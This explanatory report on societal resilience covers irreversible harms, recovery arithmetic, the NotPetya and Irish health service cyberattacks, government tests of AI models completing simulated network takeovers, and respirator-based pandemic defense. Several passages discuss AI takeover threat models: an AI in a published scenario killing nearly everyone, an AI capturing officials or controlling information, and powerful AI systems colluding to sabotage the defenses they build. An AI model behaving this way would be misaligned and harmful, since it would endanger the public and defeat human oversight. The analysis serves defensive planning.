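# Harms that societal resilience cannot undo: lethal pandemics, captured officials, corrupted information and altered values

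## What is societal resilience, and what makes a harm irreversible?

Societal resilience is a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms. Planners in disaster management, public health and engineering assume that some floods, outbreaks and breakdowns will happen whatever anyone does, so they spend money on spare capacity and repair. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence have adopted the idea for a similar reason. Safeguards on AI systems sometimes fail, and some developers release systems without any. Some attacks by people using AI, or by AI agents (systems that pursue goals with little human oversight) acting on their own, will therefore probably succeed.

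A society can live with a successful attack if it can repair the damage, but some attacks may make repair impossible. A fast-spreading pandemic could kill a large share of the people it infects. Mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in all known life, might spread with little to check them. An attacker might also control the officials who would order a response, corrupt the records and news that everyone relies on, or change what the victims want. Plans that rely on repairing the damage afterwards may fail against such attacks, so defenders need to consider what else they can do.

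### What counts as resilience

The definition above comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risk that draws on more than 100 experts. The report sorts resilience measures by function. Resistance measures make a shock less likely or less severe before it occurs, absorption measures keep critical functions running during it, recovery measures restore normal function, and adaptation measures change the system so that later shocks do less damage. Against a cyberattack, a company might require a second proof of identity at login (resistance), divide its network so that operators can isolate an infected part (absorption), rebuild its computers from offline backups without paying a ransom (recovery), and report the incident so that others can learn from it (adaptation).

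The word "resist" makes this definition very broad. It means that resilience includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, which is meant to prevent a biological attack. The same document's glossary omits "resist" but keeps the other functions. People who propose resilience as an alternative to stopping attackers usually mean absorption, recovery and adaptation, which may fail against an irreversible harm.

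Interdiction means finding and stopping a particular attacker before or during the attack. Examples include raiding a clandestine laboratory and tracing a rogue AI agent to shut it down. In DNA screening, suppliers check all orders for dangerous sequences and look into the customer when they find one. A legitimate laboratory can still get the material, while an attacker may fail to, even if nobody suspected a plot. Screening of this kind is neither interdiction nor repair.

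Little is known about how well resilience works against AI-related harms. Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence on how well most measures work in an AI context, and they take their examples from older risks that did not involve AI. Resilience is also hard to measure. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) tried out a set of resilience indicators on Australia in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*. They found it hard to judge whether the country's preparedness was adequate because they had no defined ideal state and no comparable scores for other countries.

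### Avoiding, defending and remedying

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) identifies more precisely where a society can intervene. It describes a causal chain in which a developer builds an AI capability, the capability spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, the use leads to an "initial harm", and wider damage (the "impact") follows. Many existing AI policies act on the first two links by changing what developers build or who gets access to it. Adaptation, as the paper defines it, takes those links as given and acts on the rest. Avoidance makes the harmful use more difficult or costly. Defence lowers the chance that the use leads to the initial harm. Remedy limits the damage that follows.

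This scheme works well against spear-phishing fraud, in which a criminal sends messages tailored to trick one recipient. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by one of the paper's authors, works through the case. Visible law enforcement deters some criminals (avoidance). Spam filters and public warnings stop many of the remaining messages from working (defence). Insurance or a compensation scheme then returns some or all of the money to victims (remedy). The outcome is tolerable even if each layer fails often, because victims can change stolen passwords and other money can replace what they lost.

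In the original paper's version of this example, the criminal uses spear phishing to steal documents from an arms manufacturer and sells them to a foreign state. The attack is the same in both versions, but a refund cannot undo this theft, because nobody can make the buyer forget what it has read. Bernardi and colleagues suggest planting false documents on the company's servers in advance and discouraging staff with unwritten know-how from going to work for the buyer. These measures would make the secret less useful to the buyer without making it secret again.

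### Smaller losses and rarer losses

The standard economic account of this choice between kinds of defense comes from *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972), in which Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguish self-insurance from self-protection. Self-insurance reduces the size of a possible loss, as a sprinkler system does in a fire. Self-protection reduces its probability, as replacing faulty wiring does. If *p* is the probability of a loss and *L* is its size, the expected loss is *p* × *L*, and a budget can go toward reducing either factor. *National self-insurance and self-protection against adversity* applies the same distinction to how states pursue security.

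Remedy is self-insurance in this sense. Avoidance is self-protection, and so is interdiction before an attack begins. Defence can be either, depending on whether one treats the attack or the initial harm as the event to avoid.

For irreversible harms it helps to split the size of the loss into two parts. Let *D* be the damage that an attack does and *r* the share of it that people later restore. The expected lasting loss is then

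*p* × *D* × (1 − *r*).

For phishing fraud, *r* can be close to 1, and a society can tolerate a fairly high *p*. For an irreversible harm, *r* is close to 0 and money spent on recovery achieves almost nothing, so defenders have to reduce *p* or *D* instead. Because they can reduce *D*, irreversibility alone doesn't mean they must stop every attacker. A respirator, for example, can lower *D* by keeping its wearer from becoming infected, even though it cannot reverse a death.

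Cook and Graham (1977), in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, extended Ehrlich and Becker's analysis to things that no market can replace, such as family photographs, good health or the life of a spouse or child. They asked what such a thing is worth to its owner and found two answers. Let *W* be the owner's wealth, and let *U*(*W*, kept) and *U*(*W*, lost) be how well off the owner is with and without the thing. The "ransom" *R* is the most that the owner would pay to avoid the loss:

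*U*(*W* − *R*, kept) = *U*(*W*, lost).

The "compensation" *C* is the least that would make the owner whole after losing it:

*U*(*W* + *C*, lost) = *U*(*W*, kept).

For a replaceable good, the ransom and the compensation both equal the market price. For an irreplaceable one, they can differ widely. The ransom can never exceed what the owner has, but sometimes no finite sum would compensate for the loss. We can therefore put a figure on protection from a loss even when no later payment would make up for it. Cook and Graham also show that a rational, risk-averse person will normally buy less than full insurance on an irreplaceable good, even at a fair price, and so will still be worse off if the loss occurs.

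### How recovery fails

*r* depends on what the attack destroyed, but also on the people who carry out the recovery, the information they use and whether they want to recover. An attacker can target any of the last three.

Resilience fails most simply when what is lost cannot be replaced. Stockpiled medicines can get a hospital working again after an epidemic, but they cannot bring back the patients who died. An extinct species is also lost permanently, along with whatever depended on it. The people in charge of recovery cannot reverse these losses, even if they are honest, well informed and generously funded.

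Recovery can also fail because the attacker influences the people or the information that would direct it. For a manipulated election, Bernardi and colleagues list as remedies a transparent, impartial investigation and, in extreme cases with robust evidence, a new vote. They note that Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun elections. These remedies can fail if the investigators answer to the manipulator, or if the manipulator has altered the records they consult. The ballots, polling stations and laws needed for a second vote would still exist, but no one with the authority to order it would do so, or everyone who investigated would conclude in good faith that nothing went wrong.

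In the remaining case, the victims no longer want to recover. Suppose that over some years an attacker persuades the members of a community to value obedience to the attacker above their own independence. When outsiders offer help, the members refuse it. They may hold no false belief that a fact-checker could correct, because the attacker changed what they care about. Not every change of values is damage. Gandhi and colleagues point out that the idea of resilience contains a tension between preserving a system as it was and allowing it to become something different. The change here is harmful because an attacker caused it and benefits from it.

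Captured officials, corrupted information and altered values differ from irreplaceable loss because they damage society's ability to recover. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep running a cycle: identify and assess risks, identify and assess possible responses, then implement the responses and measure whether they work. After a deadly epidemic, a society cannot restore the dead, but it can still use this cycle to develop better ventilation and faster vaccines for the next outbreak. Captured officials and false records break the cycle at several points, because assessments are wrong and responses serve someone else's interests. Altered values can stop it at the start, because nobody recognizes the change as a harm.

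When an attacker controls the leaders in charge of recovery, more resources may not help, and may even hurt, because those leaders also control the emergency powers and stockpiles meant for it. Repairable losses also become lasting ones, since captured leaders may never restore a power grid that engineers could fix in a week. But if the attack destroyed nothing irreplaceable, recovery becomes possible again as soon as someone outside the attacker's influence can act, such as a court, a neighboring country or a later generation.

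### Buterin's preconditions

Even an optimist about defense takes these failures seriously. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, has one branch in which an AI called Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, argues that such a clean victory is unlikely. Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, expects air filtering, ultraviolet disinfection, rapid testing and stronger immune defenses to blunt the attack, and prefers measures that "armor the sheep" to ones that "hunt down all the wolves". But he makes the success of these countermeasures depend on three preconditions:

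- Local authorities run physical security, including protection against disease and drones, and they are not all puppets of the attacking AI.
- The AI cannot hack the defenses of every other country, city or security zone and disable them all at once.
- The AI does not control the flow of information so thoroughly that nobody wants to do the work of self-defense.

The condition on local authorities rules out capture. The condition on hacking rules out a common-cause failure, in which many safeguards fail together for the same reason, so having several doesn't help. The condition on information covers both false beliefs and a lost will to resist. Buterin warns that an AI might convince a critical mass of people that they need no defense and that anyone who tries to build one is a criminal. None of these conditions concerns the quality of the filters or the tests.

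He thinks the condition on local authorities may or may not be met, depending on choices over the next few years. He is more hopeful about the other two. Software developers with good AI tools could find nearly all the dangerous bugs before release, and people could rely on a more fragmented information ecosystem and on loyal AI assistants that run on their own devices. Since a small number of politicians, civil servants and programmers make the decisions that matter most in a short crisis, protecting that group might be enough.

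These arguments concern technology that mostly does not exist yet, and Buterin calls them speculative. They also assume that the defenders' AI is not much weaker than the attacker's. Buterin accepts this, and writes that defense is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else keeps up. Defense could also fail if the strongest AI systems side with one another. They would probably be designing the filters, sensors and security software, and could design them badly on purpose, so an independent source of defensive technology looks like a fourth precondition.

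### Degrees of irreversibility

An irreversible harm is damage that no available effort can repair on a timescale that matters to those harmed. Each part of this definition is a matter of degree. The efforts available change with technology and wealth, and many losses are permanent for some people and temporary for others. If a captured government falls after forty years, the country's recovery comes too late for citizens who lived their whole adult lives under it.

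Whether a harm is irreversible also depends on whose loss one counts. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* presents the history of road safety as a success. Thanks to seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving, deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. But the loss was permanent for the people who had already died and for their families. Similarly, a population may regain its numbers within a generation of a pandemic, but a widow's loss remains. Even for one person, whether any sum could compensate for a loss can depend on circumstances. Cook and Graham cite the case of a destitute man who might accept a finite sum for his own life to save his family from starvation, though he would accept no sum if he were better off.

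Delay can also make a reversible harm irreversible. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some harms may be path-dependent, so that even a temporary failure to act causes permanent damage. In their example, a society might manage the early stages of labor automation fairly easily but find the instability that follows mass unemployment much harder to undo. Whether people respond in time depends on how fast they can act compared with how fast the damage grows.

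## When does an attack outrun recovery?

Recovery can fall behind because attacks come faster than people can repair the damage, or because the damage multiplies before any response takes effect. It can also fail after a single attack, if that attack causes damage that nobody can undo. Each case needs its own simple calculation, and money that helps a great deal in one may be wasted in another.

### Damage that people can repair

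Suppose attackers keep disabling a hospital's computer network, and engineers fully restore it each time. Let *U* be the average time that the network runs between a repair and the next attack, and *R* the average recovery time. The share of time that the network works, which engineers call its availability, is

*U* / (*U* + *R*).

If each attack comes 30 days after the last repair, a hospital that takes three days to repair its network has it running 91 percent of the time (30/33), and one that takes 30 days has it running 50 percent of the time (30/60). The slower hospital could raise its share to 67 percent by halving its repair time to 15 days. It would also reach 67 percent if the time between a repair and the next attack doubled to 60 days, because the share depends only on the ratio of repair time (*R*) to running time (*U*).

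Availability treats a network as either on or off, but most services fail partially and come back gradually. Michel Bruneau and colleagues, who studied how communities cope with earthquakes, proposed a finer measure in *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities* (2003). They plotted the quality of a service, *Q*(*t*), from 0 to 100 percent over time. The line drops when the earthquake strikes at time *t*₀ and climbs back to 100 by time *t*₁. The loss is the area between the line and full function:

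∫ (100 − *Q*(*t*)) d*t*, from *t*₀ to *t*₁.

If function drops at once and returns at a steady rate, this area is a triangle, which engineers, including those at the Structural Engineers Association of California (SEAOC), call the "resilience triangle". A hospital that loses all its function and regains it evenly over 30 days loses the equivalent of 15 full days of operation. If paper records let it keep working at 60 percent from the start, and it recovers evenly over the same 30 days, it loses only 6. The remedies Bernardi and colleagues list for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure include redundancy, which shrinks the triangle by reducing the initial loss, and rapid repair plans, which shrink it by shortening the recovery.

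These calculations treat the recovery time as fixed, but it depends on how many others need help. Suppose a country's specialists can restore ten hospital networks a month. They can keep up if attackers disable eight a month, but if attackers disable twelve, the backlog grows by two every month and each new victim waits longer than the last, until the attackers run out of targets or the country finds more specialists. So the recovery time of one organization that everyone rushed to help is a poor guide to recovery times when hundreds need help at once.

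### Damage that grows while people respond

Some attacks spread. Let *H*₀ be the harm at the start, *T* the time in which the harm doubles, and *L* the response lag, which runs from the start of the attack until countermeasures take effect. The harm when the response arrives is

*H* = *H*₀ × 2^(*L*/*T*).

Malware that starts on one computer and doubles its reach every three days will reach about a thousand computers after 30 days (10 doublings) and about a million after 60 days (20 doublings). Halving the lag from 60 days to 30 therefore cuts the harm about a thousandfold, whereas halving the repair time in the hospital example only raised availability from 50 to 67 percent.

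The lag includes the time to detect the attack, decide what to do and deploy the countermeasure, and saving a day at any stage reduces the harm equally. With a three-day doubling time, each extra day adds 26 percent to the harm, and a week spent deciding multiplies it by five. Defenders who can't respond any faster can try to slow the growth. If they stretch the doubling time from three days to six, a 60-day lag again allows only 10 doublings. Slowing growth matters in pandemics because an outbreak may double many times before a vaccine is ready.

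No attack can keep doubling forever, because it runs out of targets. If only 1,000 computers are vulnerable, the malware reaches all of them in about 30 days. Cutting the defenders' response time from 60 days to 40 then saves none of them, while cutting it to 15 days limits the damage to 32 computers. A modest improvement in response time can therefore achieve nothing even when a larger one would prevent most of the damage. Many attacks don't grow this way, such as the theft of a secret file, which does most of its harm as soon as the file is copied.

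### Damage that nobody can repair

Now suppose that each attack has a small chance *q* of causing irreversible harm. If the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attacks causes such harm is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If each attack has a 1 percent chance of causing irreversible harm, the chance that at least one does so passes one half at the 69th attack and reaches 63 percent by the 100th. The average recovery time does not measure this danger, because it leaves out losses that nobody can repair. If engineers repaired the damage from all the other attacks in three days each, the average would be three days even if one more attack had killed half the population. A good record is also weak evidence of safety. A country facing these odds has a 61 percent chance of getting through its first 50 attacks without permanent harm, and its officials might well conclude that it is resilient.

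Defenders can lower this risk by reducing either *q*, the chance that a single attack causes irreversible harm, or the number of attacks. Cutting *q* from 1 percent to 0.1 percent lowers the chance of irreversible harm over 100 attacks from 63 percent to about 10 percent. Cutting the number of attacks from 100 to 10 while *q* stays at 1 percent has almost the same effect.

The risk estimate depends heavily on the assumption that attacks are independent. If one hidden weakness decides the outcome of all 100 attacks, they succeed or fail together, and the chance of at least one irreversible harm could be as low as 1 percent. Defenders may also learn from the attacks they survive. If what they learn from each attack makes the next one 5 percent less dangerous, the total risk levels off at about 18 percent. Surviving repairable attacks can help defenders against irreversible ones, as long as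 they learn faster than attackers.

### Maersk and the Irish health service

In June 2017, destructive malware called NotPetya spread around the world and wrecked the computer systems of the shipping company Maersk. The company found out quickly. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, recalled a phone call at four in the morning on 27 June, according to BreachExchange's *Maersk Reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 Servers to Recover From NotPetya Attack*. ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* reports that staff installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, and that the attack cost at least $250 million.

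Snabe said that a rebuild of this size would normally take at least six months, and that volume fell by 20 percent while the company worked essentially without IT, Supply Chain Dive reported. A 20 percent shortfall over ten days equals the loss of two days of normal business, and over six months it would have equaled about 36 days. If attackers had struck again 30 days after every repair, the computers would have run 75 percent of the time with ten-day rebuilds, but only 14 percent with six-month rebuilds. These figures rest solely on Snabe's account of his own company's success. He called the rebuild a "heroic effort", and staff could hardly have repeated it every month.

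Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health services, took much longer to recover from ransomware, malware that locks files so that criminals can demand payment. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), an Irish state audit, gives the dates. The attackers infected a first workstation on 18 March 2021 and locked the HSE's files 57 days later, on 14 May. To contain the spread, the HSE shut down its entire network, which connected more than 70,000 devices at about 4,000 sites. The HSE needed another 130 days, until 21 September, to unlock every server and restore 99 percent of its applications (1,075 of 1,087, according to SC Media).

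The audit compares these times with those of 550 organizations that suffered data breaches, which took an average of 207 days to identify a breach and 70 days to contain it. The HSE was slower to recover but learned of its attack sooner, after 57 days, mostly because of when the attackers chose to act. Its security team did not detect the intruders until the ransomware ran, so an intruder who wanted to stay hidden could have done so for longer.

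The recovery also depended on the attackers. The HSE refused to pay the ransom of almost $20 million, but on 21 May the attackers still posted a link to a tool that would unlock the files. Mandiant, a security company, tested the tool and built its own version, which the HSE began using three days later. Staff had first tried to restore systems from backups, most of them on disks or tapes, and the HSE told the auditor that this would have taken much longer. Ireland would therefore need more than 130 days to recover from an attack by someone who wanted only to destroy.

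Some of the damage was permanent. Five centers stopped radiation treatment in the days after the attack, although the HSE arranged urgent care in private hospitals. Staff elsewhere used paper records and later typed them in, but the HSE reported that some data could not be recovered and that the loss would affect clinical practice for some time. The attackers had also stolen personal information. The HSE obtained a court order against sharing it, but the order could not ensure that the thieves would delete their copies.

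Reviewers from the consultancy PwC, whom the HSE hired to investigate, judged that a more sophisticated attack could have had far more severe clinical effects. They also found that the services best equipped to keep going were arguably those that had not been modernized and still relied on paper.

### How much of the lag is a choice?

Other Irish health organizations dealt with the same attackers in the same week and did much better. The attackers entered the Department of Health's network on 11 May, and its monitoring service raised the alarm two days later. That day the department told the National Cyber Security Centre, hired outside experts and installed extra protection. The attackers tried to launch their ransomware on 14 May but failed to lock most of the department's systems. Staff had their email back by 20 May. Beaumont Hospital in Dublin also acted on an alert in time to prevent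 widespread damage.

The HSE had warnings too. Beaumont alerted it on 12 May, and the HSE's own antivirus provider emailed its security team on 13 May. That day the HSE linked the suspicious activity to two of its own servers but wrongly concluded that the activity had started in a hospital, according to The Irish Times' *Timeline to a cyberattack*. As a result, it did not bring in more outside experts or contact the National Cyber Security Centre. At the time, a contractor watched the HSE's antivirus alerts from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., with someone on call at other hours. The HSE has since paid for round-the-clock monitoring.

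Organizations therefore partly choose their response lag, through what they buy and whom they call. A short lag can be expensive. The HSE spent €51 million in 2021 on recovery and better security, not counting the voluntary hospitals and much of the staff time. It first estimated that the improvements PwC recommended would cost almost €657 million over seven years. An organization that expects one repairable attack a decade might reasonably accept a slow response. That decision makes less sense if attacks become frequent, or if some do damage that nobody can repair.

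### How fast are attacks by AI systems?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models carry out cyberattacks. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step takeover of a company network, which AISI estimates would take human experts 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first time a model completed the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

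The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports later, stronger results. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI also uses a separate set of shorter cyber tasks to measure the length of task that models can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that the length at which models succeed 80 percent of the time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. AISI doesn't know whether these results mark a new, faster trend. Its longest task takes a human 12 hours, and the latest models succeed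 so often on the hardest tasks that the test can barely measure them. This doubling time describes how quickly AI models improve and is separate from *T* in the formula above, which describes how quickly an attack spreads.

Neither set of results shows how fast an AI attack runs. The 20 hours are human working time, and AISI's two posts do not give the models' running times. They report usage in tokens, the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes, with a limit of 100 million per attempt. AISI has found that token use rises steeply with the length of the task. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, an AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task. How long an attempt takes depends on how fast the model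 processes tokens. At 1,000 tokens a second, 100 million would take 28 hours, which is slower than the human expert, but at 10,000 a second they would take under three hours.

The test results show that a capable attacker no longer needs 20 hours of an expert's time for each attempt, so the number of attempts could rise sharply. If an attacker makes ten independent attempts, each with a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97 percent. Against a real company, though, the first failure might alert the defenders, who could then block the remaining attempts. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the models started with access to the network, so AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

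Some security experts think the talk of speed is misplaced. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (September 2026) argues that language models are among the slowest forms of automation. WannaCry, self-spreading ransomware from 2017, could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello". MalwareTech adds that most attackers have not adopted generative AI, and that security vendors exaggerate its use in the hope of profit. Experts at a July 2025 roundtable largely agreed about adoption, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), because criminals had little reason to change methods that were already making them plenty of money. But the roundtable took place before the 2026 tests, and its participants expected even short periods of AI autonomy to speed up attacks.

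MalwareTech is right that ordinary software spreads faster than a language model can think. But attackers also have to find a way in and adapt to each network, which is slower work that people used to do by hand. AI could speed up that work and leave the spreading to ordinary code. When the US government's cybersecurity agency lists a software flaw that attackers are already using, defenders get 15 days to deal with it, according to a Booz Allen report covered by CyberScoop. If an attack using that flaw doubled its victims every day, it would have about 33,000 times as many after 15 days. MalwareTech's warning about vendors applies to Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, but the deadline is public policy and the arithmetic doesn't depend on AI.

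AI may also help defenders respond faster. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that it could let them work faster, more consistently and at a larger scale than people can alone, though hasty deployment could introduce new weaknesses. Participants at the 2025 roundtable thought defenders were slow to adopt AI less because of the technology than because of compliance rules, the cost of fitting new tools into old systems, and the need to explain automated decisions. If these obstacles persist, attackers could gain more from AI than defenders do, even when both have the same models.

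### Slow attacks

A fast attack is not necessarily harder to undo than a slow one. NotPetya struck Maersk with almost no warning, yet the company was running again in ten days. The attackers in Ireland spent eight weeks inside the network, and nobody can be sure of getting back the patient information they stole.

A slow attack can also grow as much as a fast one if it stays hidden for long enough. Suppose an attacker gains influence over a government's officials, and the number under the attacker's influence doubles every year. A response within 60 days would hold the growth to 12 percent. But the lag includes the time it takes to notice the attack, and people may not notice gradual change. If nobody notices for ten years, the number grows about a thousandfold, as much as in an attack that doubles every three days and meets a response after 30 days.

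Better monitoring would help against such an attacker, as it helped Ireland's Department of Health, but defenders cannot shorten every delay by spending more. The department installed its extra protection in a day because the software already existed. For a new disease, someone has to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine, and an outbreak that doubles every few days may not leave enough time.

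## Can passive defenses contain a fast, highly lethal pandemic?

Passive defenses work even when nobody has identified the threat. A respirator or an air filter removes an unknown virus from the air as well as a familiar one, so a country can buy both before an outbreak begins. In a fast, highly lethal pandemic, people would have to rely on these defenses for months because no vaccine would be ready. Published estimates suggest they could keep essential services running that long at a modest cost, provided workers wear the equipment properly and keep coming to work. Stopping the outbreak altogether would be much harder.

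### Why vaccines come late

Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. The United Kingdom authorized the first vaccine backed by a large clinical trial on 2 December, 326 days later. Governments have since adopted a target of 100 days. The MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt explains in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that scientists can now design a vaccine within 24 hours of sequencing a virus. Testing, approving, manufacturing and distributing it take the rest of the time.

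Even a vaccine ready in 100 days may come too late. Researchers sequenced the Omicron variant in South Africa on 11 November 2021, and 100 days later it had infected a quarter of the US population and as much as half of Europe's. If infections double every three days, 100 days allows 33 doublings, enough to turn one infection into 8.6 billion, more than the world's population. A real outbreak would run out of people to infect before then, leaving few for the vaccine to protect.

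The 2022 US biodefense strategy allows another 30 days to supply the whole population, for a total of 130 days. Vaccine development can also fail, and scientists still have no HIV vaccine after four decades of searching. Existing stockpiles of drugs and vaccines are unlikely to protect people in the meantime, because most of these products work against only one or a few pathogens.

*Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity*, a draft essay by a former far-UVC researcher, argues for passive defenses but concedes that no law of physics prevents people from making a vaccine in a day. That is true, but a government cannot plan on one-day vaccines until someone shows how to test and distribute them at that speed.

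### Delay, detect and defend

Esvelt expects a growing number of people to become able to start a pandemic on purpose, and he groups the possible responses into delay, detection and defense. Delay means keeping dangerous information and materials away from people who might misuse them, partly by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Detection means sequencing all the genetic material in samples such as airport wastewater and looking for any sequence that becomes exponentially more common, which could reveal a previously unknown pathogen. Defense means preventing infection, because he doubts that medicine can reliably save people who are already sick.

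He would start with the workers who provide food, water, power, policing and healthcare. Each would get a powered respirator that pumps filtered air to the face and is comfortable enough to wear all day. In 2022 no affordable product met his standard.

Esvelt calls respirators an active defense because people have to choose to wear them. He reserves "passive" for fixtures such as germicidal lamps, which protect even people who don't believe there is a pandemic. Both kinds work against an unknown pathogen.

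### Why essential services may fail first

Such plans protect workers first because a disease can cut off a population's food and water long before it infects most people. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, traces how services depend on one another. Farmers need fertilizer, fertilizer plants need electricity, power stations need fuel, and fuel companies need pipelines, vehicles, communications and police. People die after about three days without water and after three weeks to three months without food.

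Workers may also stay away without being ill. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* cites a government plan that projects 40 percent absenteeism in an extreme pandemic. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025), from ALLFED, a nonprofit that studies how to feed people after disasters, describes absenteeism as potentially catastrophic for vital industries if a virus were extremely deadly and transmissible. If 40 percent of workers stay home, half the workforce will be missing once the disease disables one in six of the rest.

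The damage would also slow the response. Vaccine factories need power, supplies and staff, so the 130-day schedule depends on essential services continuing to run.

Estimates of how many workers a country must protect vary widely. Patel and colleagues use 16 million for the United States, an average of two older government estimates that they adjusted for labor force growth. Esvelt puts the share at just over 10 percent of the population, or about 34 million people, and the Federation of American Scientists counts about 50 million essential workers.

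### RAND's fast scenario

Patel and colleagues combine a near-worst-case pathogen with a near-best-case response. Their pathogen spreads through the air, including from people without symptoms, and kills everyone it infects. In return, they assume that:

- the authorities recognize the threat after the first death and respond at once
- everyone except vital workers stays at home and meets nobody from outside the household
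- vital workers miss work only if they are ill or dead, never from fear or to care for relatives
- an effective vaccine reaches the whole population 130 days after detection.

The goal is to keep at least half of the vital workers uninfected until the vaccine arrives. The paper calls this threshold arbitrary. It is meant to keep services running, and a country could meet it while losing nearly 8 million vital workers.

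For the speed of spread, they take a doubling time of 3.43 days, an estimate for COVID-19 in China's Hubei province after the lockdown of January 2020. If the outbreak starts with one infected worker, it reaches half of the 16 million after

3.43 × log₂(8,000,000) ≈ 79 days.

The vaccine would be 51 days late, even with a perfect lockdown. By the same formula, half the workers would still be uninfected on day 130 if the doubling time rose to about 5.7 days. The defenses therefore only have to slow the spread among workers by about 40 percent from the beginning, or by more if the outbreak starts with many infections at once.

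To work out what equipment this might take, Patel and colleagues model a room in which infected people breathe out virus, cleaning removes it from the air and other people breathe in what remains. The amount of virus in the air settles at the level where removal matches release. A worker's total dose then depends on that level, on how fast the worker breathes and on the hours spent in the room. To keep the average dose below one infectious dose, the protection must satisfy

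*P*ᵢ × *P*ₒ × *λ* ≥ 100,000 per hour.

*P*ᵢ is the factor by which a worker's respirator reduces the virus breathed in, and *P*ₒ is the factor by which an infected person's respirator reduces the virus breathed out. *λ* is the rate of air cleaning in equivalent air changes per hour. One equivalent air change removes or inactivates about 63 percent of the airborne pathogen in an hour.

The figure of 100,000 applies to very dangerous work, such as an emergency responder spending 100 hours in spaces with one infectious person for every ten cubic meters. It also assumes that each infectious person releases 10,000 infectious units an hour and that a single unit is enough to infect someone.

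The proposed respirator is an elastomeric half-mask, a reusable rubbery mask that covers the nose and mouth and takes replaceable filters. In a laboratory study that simulated work, some models reduced the particles wearers breathed in by a factor of 200. Patel and colleagues assume that a version without an exhalation valve would reduce the particles wearers breathe out by the same factor. Multiplying the two factors gives a combined reduction of 40,000-fold, so air cleaning would have to supply the remaining 2.5 equivalent air changes per hour.

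Portable filters could clean the air at this rate. At 100 square meters per worker and a ceiling height of three meters, the vital workplaces hold 4.8 billion cubic meters of air, which would require about 10 million cheap filter units. If the government bought everything within a year, it would pay about $800 million for the respirators and $1 billion for the filters. Spreading the purchases over three to five years could reduce the total to $900 million. These figures exclude the cost of storage and of replacing expired stock.

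### How much depends on fit and compliance

Both people in an encounter wear a respirator, so the calculation applies the protection factor twice, which compounds any shortfall. If each respirator achieved a factor of 50 rather than 200, the room would need 40 air changes per hour, about twice the rate in an aircraft cabin. US regulators assign half-masks a factor of only 10, a cautious figure meant to hold for nearly all wearers. At that factor, the room would need an impossible 1,000 air changes per hour. Even with a factor of 200, it would need 500 if the respirators had ordinary exhalation valves and filtered only incoming air.

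Respirators give their full protection only to people who have had fit testing and training, according to the National Academies' *Frameworks for Protecting Workers and the Public from Inhalation Hazards* (2022), and most of the public has had neither. Some half-masks fit most people on the first try, but Patel and colleagues still recommend that the government buy enough equipment to fit test all 16 million workers within a week.

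Nurses and paramedics would need better equipment than the basic calculation suggests. At exactly 2.5 air changes, a worker in the most exposed jobs would inhale an average of one infectious unit over the whole outbreak. If units arrive at random, about 63 percent of such workers would inhale at least one and, on the study's assumptions, die. Ten times as much protection would cut that to about 10 percent. Most workers face far less exposure, so the workforce as a whole could still meet the goal.

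Nobody has shown that the full set of passive defenses works outside a laboratory. Patel and colleagues propose a trial at fairly isolated military sites, where some would use all the measures and others would not, while researchers track ordinary respiratory infections at both. If the defenses failed, they would need more work, but success would be weaker evidence that they could contain the imagined pathogen, because it would spread much faster than flu or COVID-19.

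The evidence on cost is more encouraging. According to a Federation of American Scientists memo, an elastomeric respirator costs $20 to $40, compared with about $1 for a disposable N95, but can last for thousands of shifts. In storage, the facepiece often lasts ten years and the filters about five. A stockpile takes up an estimated 1.5 percent of the space of equivalent N95s. The memo also reports that workers prefer reusable respirators to N95s in risky environments, which matters for compliance, although a few cannot wear them for religious or medical reasons.

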